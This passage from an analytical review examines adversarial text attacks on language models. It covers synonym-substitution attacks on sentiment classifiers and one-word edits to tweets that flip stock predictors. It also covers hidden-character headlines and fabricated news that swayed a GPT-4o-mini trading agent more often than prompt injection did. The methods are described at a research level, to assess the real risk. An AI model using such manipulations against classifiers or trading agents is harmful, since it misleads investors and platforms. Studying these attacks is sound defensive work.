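The last column shows how much the attack depends on loose synonyms. Dropping the grammar rule raised success by only about one percentage point or less. These attacks could query the victim model. A transfer attack under the same rules would probably succeed even less often, because it would have the same few words to choose from and no feedback from the victim.

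The two studies seem to disagree about TextFooler because they measured different things. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 85.9% of participants' labels for TextFooler's texts matched the original, but the texts averaged only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. Changing "excellent" to "decent", for example, weakens the praise but leaves the review positive.

How far to discount a laboratory success rate therefore depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who only needs shoppers to recognise criticism can use loose synonyms, which means discounting TextFooler's success rate by about 3%. A physician who needs a medical history to remain accurate would need much stricter rules, and under those the attack lost between 84% and 94% of its successes. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) supports the stricter view, since crowd workers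 generally disagreed that the substituted words preserved the original meaning.

### Whether readers notice the edits

Participants in the 2023 study suspected 60.3% of the edited texts of having been altered by a computer, compared with 21.4% of the unedited ones. They suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

Suppose an attacker posts 100 edited reviews and the classifier mislabels 13. If the average results for human readers apply, people would still recognise the original sentiment in ten or eleven of those 13, and about four of the recognised reviews would not arouse suspicion. This estimate assumes the two judgements are independent, which they probably aren't, because an edit that confuses readers also makes them suspicious.

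A real moderator would probably notice less than the participants did, because the questionnaire had told participants that a program might have replaced some words. The judges in Morris and colleagues' test also knew to look for altered text. Their accuracy in distinguishing real from edited extracts was 69.2%, and 58.8% after the rules for replacing words became stricter, compared with 50% for guessing.

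Suspicion is also a poor basis for deleting reviews. If 20 edited reviews appeared among 2,000 genuine ones and moderators were as suspicious as the study's participants, they would flag about 12 edited and 429 genuine reviews. Fewer than 3% of the flagged reviews would be part of the attack. Many systems have no human check, so human readers may matter to an attacker only if someone investigates later.

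### Adversarial tweets and stock prices

The strongest case for serious harm is in finance. A trading program may act on one text within seconds, and an attacker can profit by betting on the price movement beforehand. A subtle edit would also help the attacker avoid alerting human traders.

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall. These models predict prices rather than label opinions, but an attacker can try to mislead them through a tweet's wording in much the same way. The researchers copied a real tweet, replaced one word with a supposed synonym, and added the result to the model's input as a quote tweet. In one example, the tweet said that details of a company's plans were "expected to be filled in", and replacing "filled" with "exercised" changed the model's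 prediction from a rise to a fall.

They also tested random edits, a control missing from many of the experiments on sentiment classifiers. The table gives results for two versions of the attack, which differ in how they search for the best edit.

| Model | Success of random edits | Success of the attack | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8%, 11.8% | 12.3, 7.3 |
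| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4%, 14.1% | 11.3, 9.0 |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5%, 19.7% | 4.6, 7.8 |

On average, random edits succeeded 45% as often as the attack. Choosing the edit carefully did help, but the attack's success rate alone would have made it look almost twice as effective as it was.

In a simulation, an investor started with $10,000 and followed Stocknet's predictions for about two years. The portfolio ended at 75% of its starting value without the attack and at 43% with it, an additional loss of $3,200. Because the strategy lost money even without the attack, a sensible investor might have abandoned it. The paper reports no profit for the attacker.

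The success rates were measured only on predictions that would have been correct without the attack, which nobody can identify until the price has moved. If the simulation selected its targets in the same way, the attacker needed to know the next day's price direction, and could have made money more easily by trading on that knowledge directly.

IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* quotes one of the researchers as saying "you don't need access to an investor's model or data". The published experiment does not establish this, because the attack uses the victim model's gradients to choose the tweet, the word and the replacement. The paper leaves attacks without such access for future work. A test with a surrogate model trained on other stocks or another period would come closer to what a real attacker could do.

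### Hidden text and false news

Later work on trading has moved towards attacks that need no surrogate. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) studied headlines with text that human readers cannot see but a language model still processes. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, the study used look-alike characters and hidden clauses, and tested nine sentiment models in a system that combined sentiment with a price forecast. Altering one day of headlines lowered annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. This maximum comes from a test system, so it is not an estimate of what investors have lost.

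Wang and Saxena instead gave ordinary but false sentences to a simulated trading agent that used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. Their attacker could post text publicly but knew nothing about the agent's model or instructions. Fabricated information changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials on average, compared with 14% for prompt injection, which tries to give a language model new instructions. Two false stories of about 30 words each succeeded every time for all 15 stocks.

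The study counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, which is a generous standard, but adding text was not enough to succeed. Removing a named source or a marker of urgency such as "BREAKING" could cut a story's success rate from 100% to zero, although its claim was the same. The agent evidently relied on superficial signs of credibility. More capable models did not solve the problem, since false facts still succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better.

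A person who believed a fake story about an arrest or a bankruptcy would also regard it as bad news, so these stories are not adversarial examples. They are like plainly negative fake reviews. An attacker who can invent such a story has little need to search for a synonym that changes a classifier's output but not a person's reading. Hidden or subtle edits have an advantage over invented stories mainly when human traders would quickly check a false claim.

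Each successful story led the simulated agent to commit about $16,000, so a thousand agents responding the same way would place about $16 million in orders. Whether those orders moved the price would depend on how heavily the stock traded, and the experiment did not model how the agents' orders would affect prices.

False text has moved markets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The market value of US shares fell by about $136 billion, within 60 seconds according to Xie and colleagues and within three minutes according to Wang and Saxena. In another case, involving the company Farmland Partners, the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports that people behind a false article had bet on a fall in the company's share price before the article appeared. In both cases, the attackers relied on a false claim that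 people and trading programs would have understood in the same way.
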